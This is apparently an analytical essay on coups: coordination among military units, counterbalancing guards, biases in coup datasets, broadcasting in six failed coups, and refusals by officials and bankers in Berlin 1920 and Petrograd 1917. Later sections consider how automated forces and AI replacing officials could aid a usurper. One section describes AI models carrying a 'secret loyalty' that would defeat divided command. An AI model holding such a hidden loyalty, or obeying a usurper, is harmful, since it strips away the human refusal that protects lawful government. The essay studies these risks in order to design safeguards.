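In 2021, days before Mohamed Bazoum's inauguration as president of Niger, members of the air force tried to seize the palace. The presidential guard beat them in a firefight, according to Janes. In July 2023 the guard itself detained Bazoum. GZERO Media's *The Graphic Truth* reported at the time that nobody could be sure whether the rest of the military supported the takeover. A government adviser quoted by Janes put the balance of power on the second morning at "50–50". The army's command then said it would back the guard to avoid a deadly clash between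 the forces. The guard's commander, Tchiani, became the country's ruler.

In August 2026 Tchiani faced a coup attempt himself. The mutineers included members of the special forces, according to RANE's *Niger Junta Thwarts Coup Attempt With Support From Russia's Africa Corps* (2026). They outnumbered the guards who confronted them at the air base but surrendered after Russian troops joined the fight. In 2023, by contrast, the guard had won because the rest of the army chose not to fight it.

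The Tokyo rebels of 1936 also started from a strong position. But Orbach recounts that their leaders, mostly lieutenants and captains, could hardly act whenever they met senior officers, and that their soldiers deserted once the army as a whole turned against them.

A plot therefore needs a few units to act and most of the others not to resist. A commander who refuses to join but keeps a battalion in barracks does nothing to stop the plotters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unit out of ten launches a coup, and that the coup fails only if at least three of the other nine resist. The coup succeeds about 74% of the time if each of the nine independently has a 20% chance of resisting, and about 9% of the time if each has a 50% chance.

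### What counterbalancing does

Some rulers counterbalance the regular army with other armed forces to try to make sure that at least one force will resist a coup. The fullest study is De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), which combines data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years with case histories. She finds that coups are less likely to succeed where presidential guards, militarised police or militias offset the regular army. But regular officers resent these forces, and their resentment can provoke new coup attempts. Counterbalancing can also turn a coup into a civil war, because it gives armed groups more reason to keep fighting.

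*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013, finds that protective measures can end a run of coups and keep a ruler in office longer, but that the general risk of a coup remains high even for long-serving rulers. These results are less encouraging for rulers than De Bruin's, but the two are compatible, because a guard may defeat many coup attempts without removing officers' reasons for making them.

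Niger also shows the danger of relying on a guard. Bazoum's guard was the force best placed to stop other soldiers from reaching him, which also made it the best placed to detain him. In 2026 the guard protected a military ruler. Dividing the armed forces protects whoever the separate forces decide to support, whether or not that is the lawful government.

### The coups that are missing

*Coups and regimes* notes only 491 coup attempts in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), a rate of about 4%. The paper connects this low rate with the high success rate of coups. A failed coup can mean prison, exile or death, so plotters act only when they have some assurance of winning.

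In the early 1930s, a group of middle-ranking Japanese officers called the Cherry Blossom Society twice planned to take power, and one plan included massacring the political leadership. Orbach writes that they backed off both times when senior generals withdrew their support or seemed about to resist. A dataset limited to overt attempts would omit both plots, and so would not show that the generals had stopped them.

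This makes the effect of any safeguard hard to measure. Suppose ten groups of officers are plotting, with chances of success of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and each acts only if its chance is above half. Five groups act, with an average chance of 75%. Then suppose the ruler sets up a guard that cuts every group's chance by 20 percentage points. Only three groups still act, with an average chance of 65%. The success rate of recorded attempts falls by ten points, but the expected number of successful coups falls by almost half, from 3.75 to 1.95.

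Officers who resent the guard could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If resentment drives some of them to make rash attempts that fail, the success rate drops even though the ruler is no safer from serious plots. A lower success rate under counterbalancing is therefore evidence that guards help, but it is a poor measure of how much they help.

Failed attempts are also easier to miss than successful ones. The Cline Center listed 1,000 events in a version that ran to 2023, and 1,161 in 2026. Of the 161 additional events, 29 are successful coups and 132 are failed attempts or conspiracies. Some of these events are recent and others reflect a broader definition, so not all of them had been missed before. But the appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) has a similar imbalance, with a section for failed attempts missing from Powell and Thyne's data and no such section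 for successful ones.

The effect on the overall success rate seems modest so far. Excluding conspiracies, the Cline Center's rate fell from 56% to 54% between the two versions. Powell and Thyne also checked for bias in which alleged coups they could not verify. The unverified share was highest in regions with less Western news coverage, but the differences between regions were not statistically significant. Their test covers only coups that an earlier researcher had listed, so it would miss an unlisted plot that ended with a few quiet arrests.

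### Why the data cannot rank the functions

Comparing armed units with the other functions would require knowing, for each coup, whether the plotters controlled the broadcaster, whether the ministries obeyed them and whether the central bank kept paying. The main datasets rarely record any of this. The Center for Systemic Peace records whether a successful coup led to a steep fall in a country's democracy score or a near-total collapse of central authority, but these are consequences of the coup. Albrecht and colleagues have collected data on the resources plotters used, which might eventually allow part of the comparison.

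Soldiers appear in almost every case, partly because of how the datasets define a coup attempt. Singh counts an event only if some portion of the military, police or security forces takes part, and Albrecht and colleagues count only attempts by officers. These datasets can't show how usurpers would fare without armed units, because they exclude such cases. Powell and Thyne's broader definition helps a little, since it includes civilians such as Dia who needed the army's support and did not get it.

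Coup datasets count a coup as successful after only a short time in power, so they also miss slower refusals by officials and bankers. For that reason, officials don't necessarily matter less just because statistical studies cover soldiers much more. The data do support the narrower conclusion that, within the army, the attitude of units outside the plot often matters more than the size of the force inside it.

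### Dividing command of automated forces

None of these studies covers armies with large automated forces, so applying them to such forces requires inference. In the ten-unit example, one unit launches the coup, at least three of the other nine must resist to defeat it, and each has a 20% chance of resisting. Suppose four of the nine are automated and the plotters persuade one commander of automated units to stand aside.

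If each of the four automated units has its own commander, a single accomplice among them removes one possible source of resistance and raises the plotters' chance of success from 74% to about 80%. An accomplice who commands all four units removes four possible sources and raises the chance to about 94%. Dividing command helps here because it limits what the plotters gain from one accomplice.

But dividing automated forces among four commanders would offer little protection if all four units ran the same AI model and that model had a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. It would also offer little protection if one contractor could disable all four units. Separate command would therefore require separate control of software, updates and communications as well as separate officers.

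A safeguard that only makes machines stop could also help plotters when a coup needs most units to stand aside. If all four automated units shut down whenever their chain of command was in dispute, the chance of success would again be 94%, because four units that might have resisted no longer could. Shutting them down is still better than letting the plotters use them.

Machines that always defend the sitting government would remove the human judgement that makes it risky for a ruler to give illegal orders. They would protect a president who had just shut down parliament as readily as one facing a coup. They might also make civil war more likely. Officers often back down because they don't want to fight their comrades, and rival automated forces would lack that restraint unless their designers built in an equivalent.

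A rule requiring people to approve automated units' orders would therefore have to cover orders to resist a coup as well as orders to carry one out. It would need several people who can authorise a defence quickly, so that plotters can't paralyse the units by detaining one person. Some of those people should be protected from dismissal by the ruler, who could otherwise replace anyone who refused to approve an order.

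## Case histories of broadcasting and other public communication

If a coup depends on most units standing aside, it matters who can reach their commanders in the first hours and whom they believe. In six attempts between 1944 and 2025, plotters and their opponents competed to reach and convince these commanders. All six attempts failed, so they are weaker evidence of how plotters succeed at this than of how they fail.

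| Case | What the plotters held | What they lacked | People whose cooperation mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, July 1944 | An army headquarters and its teleprinters | Hitler's death, and control of the radio news | Signals staff, the radio director, district commanders |
| Algiers, April 1961 | The city and its radio station | Paris, and any means of stopping conscripts from listening to it | Conscripts and pilots |
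| Spain, February 1981 | Parliament, the streets of Valencia and, briefly, the state television studios | The king's support | Regional commanders and a television crew |
| Moscow, August 1991 | Central television and most of the troops | Confidence that the troops would attack | News staff and the commanders of assault units |
| Turkey, July 2016 | The state channel and some army and air force units | The president, the private channels and most of the army | Television presenters and commanders outside the plot |
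| Benin, December 2025 | State television for a few minutes, and two captive senior officers | The presidential residence and the rest of the army | Transmission staff and the presidential guard |

### An order by teleprinter and the news on the radio

The officers who tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 relied mainly on military messages. *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander, 2019) describes the telex they had prepared for Germany's 17 military districts. It announced that Hitler was dead, accused a clique of party leaders of trying to seize power, and transferred executive authority to the army. The text in *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group* (German History in Documents and Images) appeals to commanders in the army, navy and air force, not to the public. Many of these commanders had to take the message on trust, because the plan needed the spontaneous cooperation of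 senior officers who knew nothing about it (German History in Documents and Images, *SS Units Seize the Headquarters of the Conspiracy against Hitler*).

The plotters had also meant to control the radio and the army's telephone lines. *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs* (Heinemann 2020) attributes much of what went wrong on 20 July to a false start on 15 July. The plotters sent out the first alerts that morning, but Claus von Stauffenberg, who was carrying the bomb, did not set it off, and they barely managed to pass the alerts off as an exercise. They could not do that twice, so on 20 July they sent the alerts only in the afternoon, after the explosion, and the districts needed time to decode them. In most districts the telex announcing Hitler's death arrived together with radio reports that he had survived, and most of the commanders waited.

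Soldiers acting for the plotters occupied Berlin's broadcasting house that afternoon. Its director promised to stop the programmes but kept broadcasting the news that Hitler was alive. At the plotters' own headquarters, Wolfram Röhrig, the lieutenant in charge of signals, began to delay their messages. Jander writes that Stauffenberg kept assuring the districts until 9.05 in the evening that Hitler was dead.

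A commander who read the telex could not tell what the other 16 districts were doing about it, but when he heard the radio, he could assume that the other commanders were listening too. This mattered because officers in a coordination game need to know what other officers believe. The radio bulletins informed the public about who governed and also helped officers judge each other's beliefs, neither of which the telex did very well.

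The clearest sign that information changed what soldiers did comes from Major Otto Ernst Remer's guard battalion. Its men began sealing off the government quarter for the plotters soon after five o'clock. One of Remer's officers became suspicious and took him to Goebbels, who put him on the telephone to Hitler. By about seven Remer had promised to crush the coup. The battalion had changed sides in roughly two hours, though the cause was a private call from a man whose voice Remer trusted, not a broadcast. (AI can now imitate voices, so such a call would be weaker proof today.)

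Staff officers at the plotters' headquarters, rather than Remer's soldiers, overpowered the plotters. Heinemann shows that the first of Remer's soldiers arrived at about 11.30, an hour after shooting had broken out in the corridors. The staff officers had not known about the plot, but they had heard the radio and begun to wonder whether their superiors were drawing them into a coup. They also freed General Friedrich Fromm, who had refused to join the plot because he had telephoned Hitler's headquarters and learned that Hitler was alive. The plotters had locked him up for refusing.

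Heinemann considers Hitler's survival the most important cause of the failure. Orbach thinks controlling the radio might have isolated Hitler for long enough, but would have been extremely difficult. The telephone calls to Fromm and Remer support his caution, since silencing the radio would have left both lines open.

### Speaking to soldiers over their officers' heads

The rebel generals in Algiers in 1961 held the local radio station and could tell the city that the army was in charge. But they could not stop a broadcast from France, and many of their conscripts owned small, battery-powered transistor radios. When President de Gaulle forbade every soldier to carry out the rebels' orders, he reached the men without needing their officers or any engineer in Algeria.

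De Gaulle's speech made it an offence to obey the rebel officers, so conscripts who were already reluctant could refuse their orders without committing mutiny. Many conscripts stayed in their barracks, but it is hard to say how much the speech caused this, because pilots and strikers were also working against the revolt and some senior commanders in Algeria had held back from the start.

King Juan Carlos of Spain did something similar on the night of 23 February 1981. Civil guards had stormed parliament and were holding its members, and General Jaime Milans del Bosch had put tanks on the streets of Valencia. Soldiers had occupied the state broadcaster's studios for part of the evening, but after they left, a television crew was able to film the king at his palace. Singh told On the Media, an American public radio programme, that the king appeared in uniform with all his medals and that this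 broadcast defeated the coup.

King Juan Carlos's television broadcast probably did not stop Spain's 1981 coup attempt by itself. He had spent the evening telephoning the regional commanders, and most had not moved their troops by the time he appeared on television, after one in the morning. The broadcast showed each commander that the others had received the same answer, which the calls could not do, and it ended any chance of claiming that the king secretly approved. Milans del Bosch withdrew his tanks in the hours that followed. The calls and the broadcast worked together, and we cannot know what either would have achieved alone.

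Both men also had an authority that few other speakers had. De Gaulle was a general and head of state, and the king was commander-in-chief. An opposition politician given the same airtime would have reached as many people, but soldiers could not have treated the speech as an order.

### Holding the main channel and losing

Unlike the German officers, the Soviet plotters of August 1991 controlled central television, and they had detained Gorbachev in Crimea. But they did not control everything that the station's journalists put on the air. On the first evening, the main news programme showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, standing on a tank and calling for resistance.

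According to Orbach's summary of Singh, Yeltsin's side then tried to influence officers by spreading misinformation that the plotters were decrepit generals without support and that soldiers were deserting them in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and called off the attack on the Russian parliament at the last moment. The false reports of desertion had affected the plotters even though they were best placed to know the reports were false. The crowd outside the parliament also put pressure on them, because an assault would have meant killing civilians, and commanders could balk at that whatever they thought their colleagues would do.

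Turkish officers had some reason to expect a coup to succeed, because four of the six earlier attempts at military intervention since 1950 had worked (Esen and Gumuscu, 2017, *Turkey*). On the night of 15 July 2016, plotters took over the state channel, and a newsreader read their statement. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who was on holiday and still free, appeared on the private channel CNN Türk by video call from a phone and asked people to go out into the streets. Crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup. General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the army in Istanbul, told Turkish television that the plotters were a small group, a message for other officers as much as for the public.

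Orbach argues that these plotters did what Singh recommends, but Singh disagrees. In the On the Media interview, he says that they did not shut down CNN Türk until after Erdoğan had spoken, and that an anonymous statement read by a newsreader lacked credibility. When a general shows his face, viewers infer that he expects to win, because he will be severely punished if he loses. Singh's book, published two years before the coup, had already argued that the content of the announcement matters as well as the capture of the station.

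Invented numbers can illustrate his point about faces. Suppose half of all plots are strong, and leaders show their faces in 90% of strong plots but only 30% of weak ones. An officer who sees a general on television should then think the plot is 75% likely to be strong, while an officer who hears an anonymous statement should think it 12.5% likely. But if leaders of weak plots learn to show their faces 90% of the time too, the officer can't infer anything from seeing one, and the likelihood returns to 50%.

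Plotters with guns could make the newsreader read their words, but this gave them no credibility, because viewers had no reason to think she had chosen their side. Software could have replaced her voice and face, but like her, it could not have given viewers evidence that a powerful officer had risked his life on the coup.

Other writers put less weight on the statement. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists the failure to control the media alongside the failure to arrest the president and prime minister. In *Why Turkey’s Coup d’État Failed*, Luttwak (2016) thinks the plotters' worst mistake was to leave the head of government free, and the next worst was to leave loyal tanks, helicopters and jets able to move against them. These explanations overlap. Erdoğan could speak because nobody had caught him, and his speech mattered because forces and crowds could still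 respond.

### Benin: a broadcast after a lost battle

The plotters in Benin went on television only after losing their main fight. Benin Web TV summarised a timeline given by Colonel Dieudonné Djimon Tévoédjrè, who commands the Republican Guard. At 2.10 on the morning of 7 December 2025, two generals reported armed men at their homes. At around five, mutineers attacked President Talon's residence, and the guard beat them back after 45 minutes of heavy fighting. The mutineers then drove to the national television station, broadcast briefly and retreated to a military base at Togbin. The colonel had reason to flatter his unit, but ThePrint also puts the attack on the residence before the broadcast.

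On air, the soldiers followed much of Singh's advice. They showed themselves, announced that they had removed Talon, and named Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri as their leader. Their comrades had also captured the army's chief of staff (Ford, *Benin*, 2025), so the officer best placed to contradict them could not speak. The message looped for some minutes before the signal went off (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Bénin : un an après, retour sur la tentative de coup d’État*, 2026). But the guard had just seen them lose and knew that Talon was safe.

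Loyal forces regained control the same day, with air support from Nigeria and intelligence from France, according to International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025). Tévoédjrè adds that a Nigerian aircraft struck the mutineers at Togbin and that French special forces helped with the final sweep of the base. Benin is therefore a poor test of whether broadcasts persuade soldiers, because a better announcement might have won over a few more officers but would not have stopped the Nigerian aircraft.

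The announcement of victory might have stopped Nigeria from intervening in Benin. In *Benin coup attempt exposes Nigeria's waning power* (Jamiu, 2025), the researcher James Barnett says Nigeria had only a short time to help halt the coup before it faced another hostile military government next door. After the 2023 coup in Niger, the West African bloc ECOWAS threatened to intervene but never did. Foreign governments are therefore a third audience for an announcement of victory, after the public and the army, and in Benin they were probably the most important one.

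One prosecution may indicate how Beninese officers outside the plot reacted. *Bénin : Un officier poursuivi après un message de félicitations à Pascal Tigri* (Tognon, 2026) reports that prosecutors have charged a lieutenant-colonel over a message congratulating Tigri. An officer who thought the coup had succeeded would have good reason to send congratulations early, but sympathy could explain the message just as well. The authorities have detained about 80 people, according to allAfrica's *Bénin* (2026), so later trials may show what other officers believed that morning.

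### Is one television station still worth seizing?

Luttwak discounts "the radio station" for two reasons, the number of broadcasters and the rise of social media. More broadcasters would mean that plotters need to control more stations, which is how Charles Glass of the Times Literary Supplement read the revised edition of Luttwak's book. But if all broadcasting has lost its influence to social media, capturing every station would gain them little.

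Plotters have continued to treat broadcasting as important. After the Benin attempt, Christopher Fomunyoh of the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, said that soldiers bursting onto national television had become commonplace in most of West Africa within three or four years (DW, *With Benin elections near, failed coup shakes democracy*, 2025). In Niger in August 2026, mutineers again blocked access to the state broadcaster.

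Plotters' use of state television is evidence of what they believe about it, and they may be copying earlier coups. The timing of the broadcast also matters. In Niger in 2023, officers detained President Bazoum in the morning and were still holding him when they appeared on state television that night. Their announcement helped them keep what they had already taken, and other commanders could check its central claim. In Benin, the soldiers tried to use television to make up for a failed attack. Counting both as cases in which plotters "went to state television first" would hide the main difference between them.

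State television is useful for holding power as well as for taking it. Benin's interior minister announced in a Facebook video that the coup had failed, according to Africanews' *Benin coup attempt thwarted by soldiers loyal to the Republic, minister says* (2025), and La Nouvelle Tribune describes the announcement as a televised statement. Talon also went on national television that evening. In Niger, days after the mutiny, the junta broadcast a captain's testimony on state television that accused France and several neighbouring countries of supporting the mutiny, according to allAfrica's *Niger* (2026).

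Beninese prosecutors evidently also thought social media could do harm. *Coup d'État déjoué au Bénin* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a court sentenced the journalist Angela Kpeidja to 24 months in prison, 12 of them suspended, over two Facebook posts written during the coup attempt. The sentence shows that the authorities were prepared to punish such posts, but it is not evidence that hers influenced any soldier.

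Luttwak seems right that controlling one station no longer gives plotters a monopoly, since Erdoğan and the Beninese minister both answered through channels the plotters did not hold. But these cases support a narrower conclusion than his, because a national broadcast can still let every officer know what every other officer has just heard. Singh told On the Media that it was not yet clear whether social media could do the same.

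More channels also don't save a ruler who has lost the support of his soldiers. Bazoum posted a defiant message online while his own guard held him. A month later Ali Bongo, the deposed president of Gabon, appealed to friends abroad in a video from detention. Millions of people could see the messages, but no force came to free either man.

CNN Türk's staff helped to defeat a coup by keeping a channel open, and in Benin someone hindered one by cutting a channel off. Neither La Nouvelle Tribune nor Africanews identifies who cut the signal or why. A safeguard that made any shutdown slow and difficult would have protected Erdoğan's call, but it would also have left Tigri's men on the air for longer. Requiring several people to approve a shutdown makes most sense where a single order could silence many channels at once, because such an order would restore the monopoly that plotters have lost.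 For a single station, making sure that others can reply is probably more useful.

### What six failures can establish

The Moscow and Turkey cases each show on their own that holding the main television channel is not enough to win. The case of the Berlin director shows that occupying a station does not guarantee control of what it transmits. But none of the six cases can show that broadcasting is unnecessary, because that would require a coup that succeeded without any public announcement.

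The order of events within a case can also rule out explanations. Benin's plotters lost at the president's residence before their broadcast, so it can't have caused that defeat. Remer's battalion obeyed the plotters until his call with Hitler and then opposed them, while its men, weapons and position stayed the same. That change is better evidence about the effect of communication than any comparison between Berlin and Ankara, which differ in almost everything else.

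These cases can't show how often communication decides a coup, because they are famous partly for the memorable story that a voice on the radio or a face on a phone makes. In all six, a leader whom many soldiers recognised was free as well as able to speak. Hitler, de Gaulle, Juan Carlos, Yeltsin, Erdoğan and Talon could all give orders, meet commanders or rally guards by other means, so the cases can't separate the effect of public communication from that of being free. The cases of Bazoum and Bongo suggest that being free matters more, but two more hand-picked cases can't prove it.

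A fair test would need both successful and failed coups, chosen without regard to broadcasting's role in them. For each coup, researchers would have to record when each side first spoke, which officers heard it, and which units had already moved by then. The timing of unit movements is the hardest to establish, because officers who waited to see who would win seldom admit it afterwards.

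## Case histories of civil servants and banks that refused

In March 1920 a brigade of soldiers occupied Berlin's government quarter and held it for four days, and no unit attacked them. Their leaders still had to give up after officials, bankers and millions of workers refused to cooperate. Officials and bankers in Petrograd refused to work for the Bolsheviks in November 1917 and held out much longer, but the Bolsheviks got the money they wanted and stayed in power for some 70 years.

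### Berlin, March 1920

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men, so the government planned to disband most of the Freikorps, private armies on the state's payroll. One of them, Hermann Ehrhardt's brigade of 5,000 to 6,000 men, was stationed about 20 kilometres from Berlin. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around the capital, protested to President Friedrich Ebert on 10 March and lost his post the next day. He decided to overthrow the government at once and recruited Wolfgang Kapp, a former Prussian official, to lead a new one. Körner (2023) recounts in *Der Prozess gegen die Kapp-Putschisten vor dem Reichsgericht*, a history of the later treason trial, that Kapp had made no concrete preparations for governing.

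Nearly all the generals advised the government against fighting the brigade. The cabinet fled to Dresden and then to Stuttgart, and its press chief left behind a call for a general strike in the names of the Social Democratic ministers. The brigade reached the Brandenburg Gate at about 7 a.m. on Saturday 13 March, and Kapp declared himself chancellor.

Arnold Brecht, a senior official at the Chancellery, had stayed in the building. He remembered how bare the first decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp, so he put all the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat. In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (Brecht 1966), he recalls that a man came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked if he would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht answered that he knew only Chancellor Bauer, and left with the stamps. One of his colleagues was less firm, and travelled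 with letters of recommendation from both sides, showing whichever suited the people who stopped his car.

Lüttwitz had promised his soldiers higher pay. But the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, would not honour a payment order from the "unauthorised" Kapp. Ehrhardt said he was no bank robber and gave up the promised rise, according to Körner.

Kapp could not find ministers either. Conservative politicians came to the Chancellery for talks, but hardly any would join a cabinet that would end their careers if it failed. Two of the men he was considering as ministers preferred to wait. Gustav Stresemann, who led the German People's Party, would neither condemn the putsch nor work for it. These politicians were in much the same position as the officers in Singh's coordination game.

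The strike began in Berlin on 14 March and spread across the country the next day, eventually involving up to 12 million workers. By 15 March the capital had no traffic, electricity, gas or running water, according to the German History in Documents and Images site. Lower-ranking officials stopped work too, and military units in the city could communicate only by courier. Kapp's side threatened to shoot strikers, but the strike continued. On 17 March Kapp and Lüttwitz gave up, after politicians from two right-wing parties promised to press for early elections and an amnesty. The unions kept the strike going until 22 March to win political demands of their own.

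### Petrograd, November 1917 to March 1918

The Bolsheviks sent sailors to occupy Russia's State Bank on the night they took power, 7 November. (All dates here follow the Western calendar, which was 13 days ahead of Russia's.) Their government, the Council of People's Commissars, then asked for ten million roubles. Ivan Shipov, the bank's manager, and his staff said they could not transfer the money without an order from the State Treasury.

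The best account of what followed is *How We Got Control of the State Bank* (Obolenskii-Osinskii, 1918), by the Bolshevik whom the government put in charge of the bank. He wrote it a year later and had good reason to make his side look resourceful, but he openly admits how little it knew.

The government first tried a show of force, sending soldiers and sailors to march up to the bank with a band. The bank's guards and junior employees had supported the Bolsheviks until then, but they feared looting and objected, so the soldiers withdrew. *The Bolsheviks Versus the Deep State* (O'Donnell, 2017) says Trotsky led this visit, but Obolenskii-Osinskii names Vyacheslav Menzhinsky, the finance commissar, and an officer called Muraviev.

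Around 24 November the government dismissed Shipov and appointed Obolenskii-Osinskii in his place. Shipov's two assistants refused to carry out a decree ordering the transfer and lost their jobs the same day. The next morning all but four or five of the bank's officials were on strike. Accountants came to work but did not know how to proceed without their superiors, and none of the new managers knew the bank's procedures. Menzhinsky had earlier been so short of candidates that he offered the directorship to a visitor who mentioned having studied finance in London. The visitor, who held the post for three days, describes the offer in *New Director of the State Bank* (Pestkovskii, 1922).

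On the second day of the strike, the Bolsheviks had sailors bring in the three men who looked after the keys and seals of the main cash office. The men refused to resume work but gave up the keys when threatened with arrest. On 26 November Lenin signed the *Anordnung des Rates der Volkskommissare* (1917), an order to jail bank employees who would neither recognise the government nor hand over the bank's business.

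Even with the keys, the new managers waited three days before taking any money, because they feared the remaining accountants would strike too. Then they put a government decree in the cash box and took out five million roubles, half their original request. They had to press the cashier to enter the sum in the ledger. The accountants grumbled until two dozen armed soldiers lined up beside the table. To calm the accountants afterwards, the managers let them elect two cashiers to oversee how the government spent the money.

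The State Bank delayed the first payment by about three weeks. Obolenskii-Osinskii's *Origin of Vesenkha* (1918) says the bank was running "at top speed" by early December, which is probably an exaggeration.

Officials elsewhere in Petrograd were also on strike. When Trotsky introduced himself at the foreign ministry on 9 November, the staff laughed and went home, according to Delo Naroda's *Strike of State Employees* (1917), a newspaper report from the next day. Nobody counted the strikers, but the state had employed around 70,000 people in the city before the First World War, and O'Donnell finds that most offices took part in some way. The 7,000 members of the private bank employees' union also joined. Some groups held out for a month and others for two. The longest strike, by bankers in the former finance ministry, lasted until mid-March 1918, about four months after the seizure of power.

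Arrests helped to end the strikes. On 19 December the government discussed the danger of a national strike by officials and asked Felix Dzerzhinsky to form a commission to fight it, according to its minutes, *Aus dem Protokoll Nr. 20 der Sitzung des Rates der Volkskommissare* (1917). The commission became the Cheka, the first Soviet secret police.

The Bolsheviks also removed the strikers' other sources of work. On 27 December troops occupied Petrograd's private banks, and the Central Executive Committee's *Nationalization of Banks* (1917) merged them into the State Bank. The city's telephones were off that day so that bankers could not contact one another (Ratkovsky 2025, *Вячеслав Рудольфович Менжинский и национализация частных банков в Петрограде в 1917 году*). By the summer of 1918, one official quoted by O'Donnell could see "no field of action for me except in the service of the state".

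### Why one refusal held and the other did not

The number of people who could refuse varied enormously, and the larger group did not always hold out better.

| Refusal | People whose refusal mattered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Reichsbank payment, Berlin | Probably a few directors | Until the putsch collapsed, four days at most |
| Ministries, Berlin | A few dozen senior officials at most, then their staff | Four days |
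| General strike, Germany | Up to 12 million workers | About nine days, including five after Kapp gave up |
| State Bank payment, Petrograd | Shipov and two assistants, then three men with keys and seals | About three weeks |
| Officials' strike, Petrograd | Probably tens of thousands | One to four months |

Both banks refused armed men, but the men differed in what they were willing to do next. Ehrhardt had thousands of soldiers in the city but would not use them to take money from the Reichsbank, so the bank's refusal depended on his restraint. The Bolsheviks also hesitated, but they eventually threatened the people who held the keys and put soldiers beside the cash.

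The people who refused in Berlin were also more united. Workers and officials rejected the same government at the same time, so Kapp lost his ministries and his electricity within days. In Petrograd the railway union refused to take orders from the Bolsheviks and discussed a strike, but there was no general strike in support of the officials. Even inside the offices, couriers, caretakers and other unskilled staff stayed at work and told the Bolsheviks useful things, such as where their bosses lived.

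Neither side in Petrograd had many trained people to spare, but the Bolsheviks had time to find some. Only four or five Bolsheviks belonged to the bank employees' union, according to Ratkovsky, and Menzhinsky often had to do his own clerical work. He turned to old acquaintances and to sympathisers from two private banks. His elder brother, who had worked for years at the State Bank and the finance ministry, advised him unofficially. Workers' organisations and hospital insurance boards lent other bookkeepers. Newcomers from the provinces and junior officials who wanted promotion later filled many of the vacant posts.

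Kapp had only four days, and he needed more cooperation than the Bolsheviks did because he wanted to take over a working state, with ministers and conservative allies. The Bolsheviks wanted to replace the old administration anyway. O'Donnell argues that this made them less vulnerable to the disorder, and that the strike helped them by pushing them to build their own organisations. Officials at a Moscow bank branch later wondered whether the Bolsheviks would have settled for adapting the upper ranks of the administration if nobody had gone on strike. We can't know, but refusal is a weaker threat against rulers who don't mind if an institution stops working.

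Missed wages can weaken both a new government and the people refusing to work for it. Kapp's government fell before ordinary wages became a serious problem, and money was urgent only because Lüttwitz had promised a pay rise. In Petrograd, Shipov refused the Bolsheviks but kept the bank open to everyone else. In one week in mid-November it paid out more than 600 million roubles to the army, representatives of the old government and charities such as soup kitchens. Soldiers therefore had less reason to turn against the new government over missing pay. Cutting off the army as well might have put more pressure on the Bolsheviks, but it could also have given soldiers a reason to break into the vaults. The strikers lived on strike funds, which eventually ran out.

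A government that has promised to pay its soldiers on Monday can't wait for a central bank's staff to give in, as it could if it didn't need the money for a month. Money can also become an issue on the first night, as it did in South Korea in December 2024, when the finance minister received a memo about emergency funds.

### Did the army decide it?

Kapp may have failed mainly because the army was divided. The commands in East Prussia, Pomerania, Brandenburg and Silesia accepted his government, while the troops in Stuttgart stayed loyal to the old one. The general in Dresden would not commit to either. In the end, Lüttwitz's own commanders deserted him.

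Brecht recalls that only one of the generals whom the defence minister consulted favoured military action. Chancellor Bauer made the army sound more loyal. He told reporters on 16 March that a large part of it had stood behind the government and been ready to fight, according to *Zu den Berliner Vorgängen*, a newspaper report of the time. But he was explaining why his cabinet had fled.

Splits within the army don't explain the timing of the putsch's collapse very well. Kapp needed most units to stand aside, and they did. No force attacked him between 13 and 17 March, while the strike grew from a written appeal into a shutdown of the capital. Lüttwitz's commanders abandoned him only after that. The splits probably mattered more because they kept the plotters from breaking the strike. Soon afterwards the army crushed left-wing risings in the Ruhr and Thuringia, so its commanders could get soldiers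 to fight workers when they agreed to. If they had all backed Kapp, the strike might well have failed.

Incompetence is another possible explanation. Brecht blames the quick collapse equally on the shallowness of the plot, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of most state secretaries, the top officials in the ministries. *Hetzpolitik — Aufbaupolitik*, an article in a German periodical of the time, notes that the plotters left the Reichsbank, the post, the telegraph office and the railway ministry unoccupied, which Malaparte would have considered fatal. But it also suited the defendants at the 1921 trial to look like bungling amateurs, and conservative witnesses were anxious to blame Kapp and Lüttwitz and protect General Erich Ludendorff, who had worked with Kapp since 1919. The Bolsheviks were also inexperienced in banking, but they had time to learn.

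The officials' contribution is harder to judge because their refusal overlapped with the strike. Brecht was one of the officials and might overrate their role. Officials in the eastern provinces went along with Kapp. The Reichsbank's refusal can't have been enough by itself, since Körner describes it as the first thing to go wrong and Kapp stayed for several days. Roberts and Sharp are right that consent mattered in Berlin, but the officials' consent alone might not have been enough.

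### A few signatures and millions of strikers

AI would affect a bank's refusal differently from a general strike, because replacing only a few of the bank's staff can remove a protection that looks strong. If a payment needs approval from three officials, and each independently has an even chance of giving in, all three will give in about 12% of the time. If software that obeys the usurper replaces two of them, the chance of approval rises to 50%, and if it replaces all three, nobody is left to refuse.

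Millions of strikers are harder to replace, but a regime doesn't have to replace all of them. If a capital needs 60% of its normal services to function, a strike that stops 80% of human work succeeds without automation, because only 20% of services continue. If machines do a quarter of all the work, 40% of services continue, which is still too little. If machines do half, 60% continue and the city can function, although four-fifths of its workers are still on strike.

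Real services aren't interchangeable, so the strike was more fragile than this example suggests. Only a small share of Germany's strikers worked in Berlin's power stations, gasworks and waterworks. Automating those would have kept Kapp's headquarters running even while millions stayed at home, though it would not have given him ministers or persuaded the provinces to obey him.

In Petrograd the main thing missing was knowledge of the bank's procedures. The accountants who came to work on the first morning could count and carry money, but they needed instructions. An AI system with access to the procedures could have told them what to do, and might have shortened a delay of weeks to a day or two. Strikers also took keys, ciphers and account numbers home, much as Brecht took the stamps. Officials who walk out cannot withhold credentials this way if software holds them.

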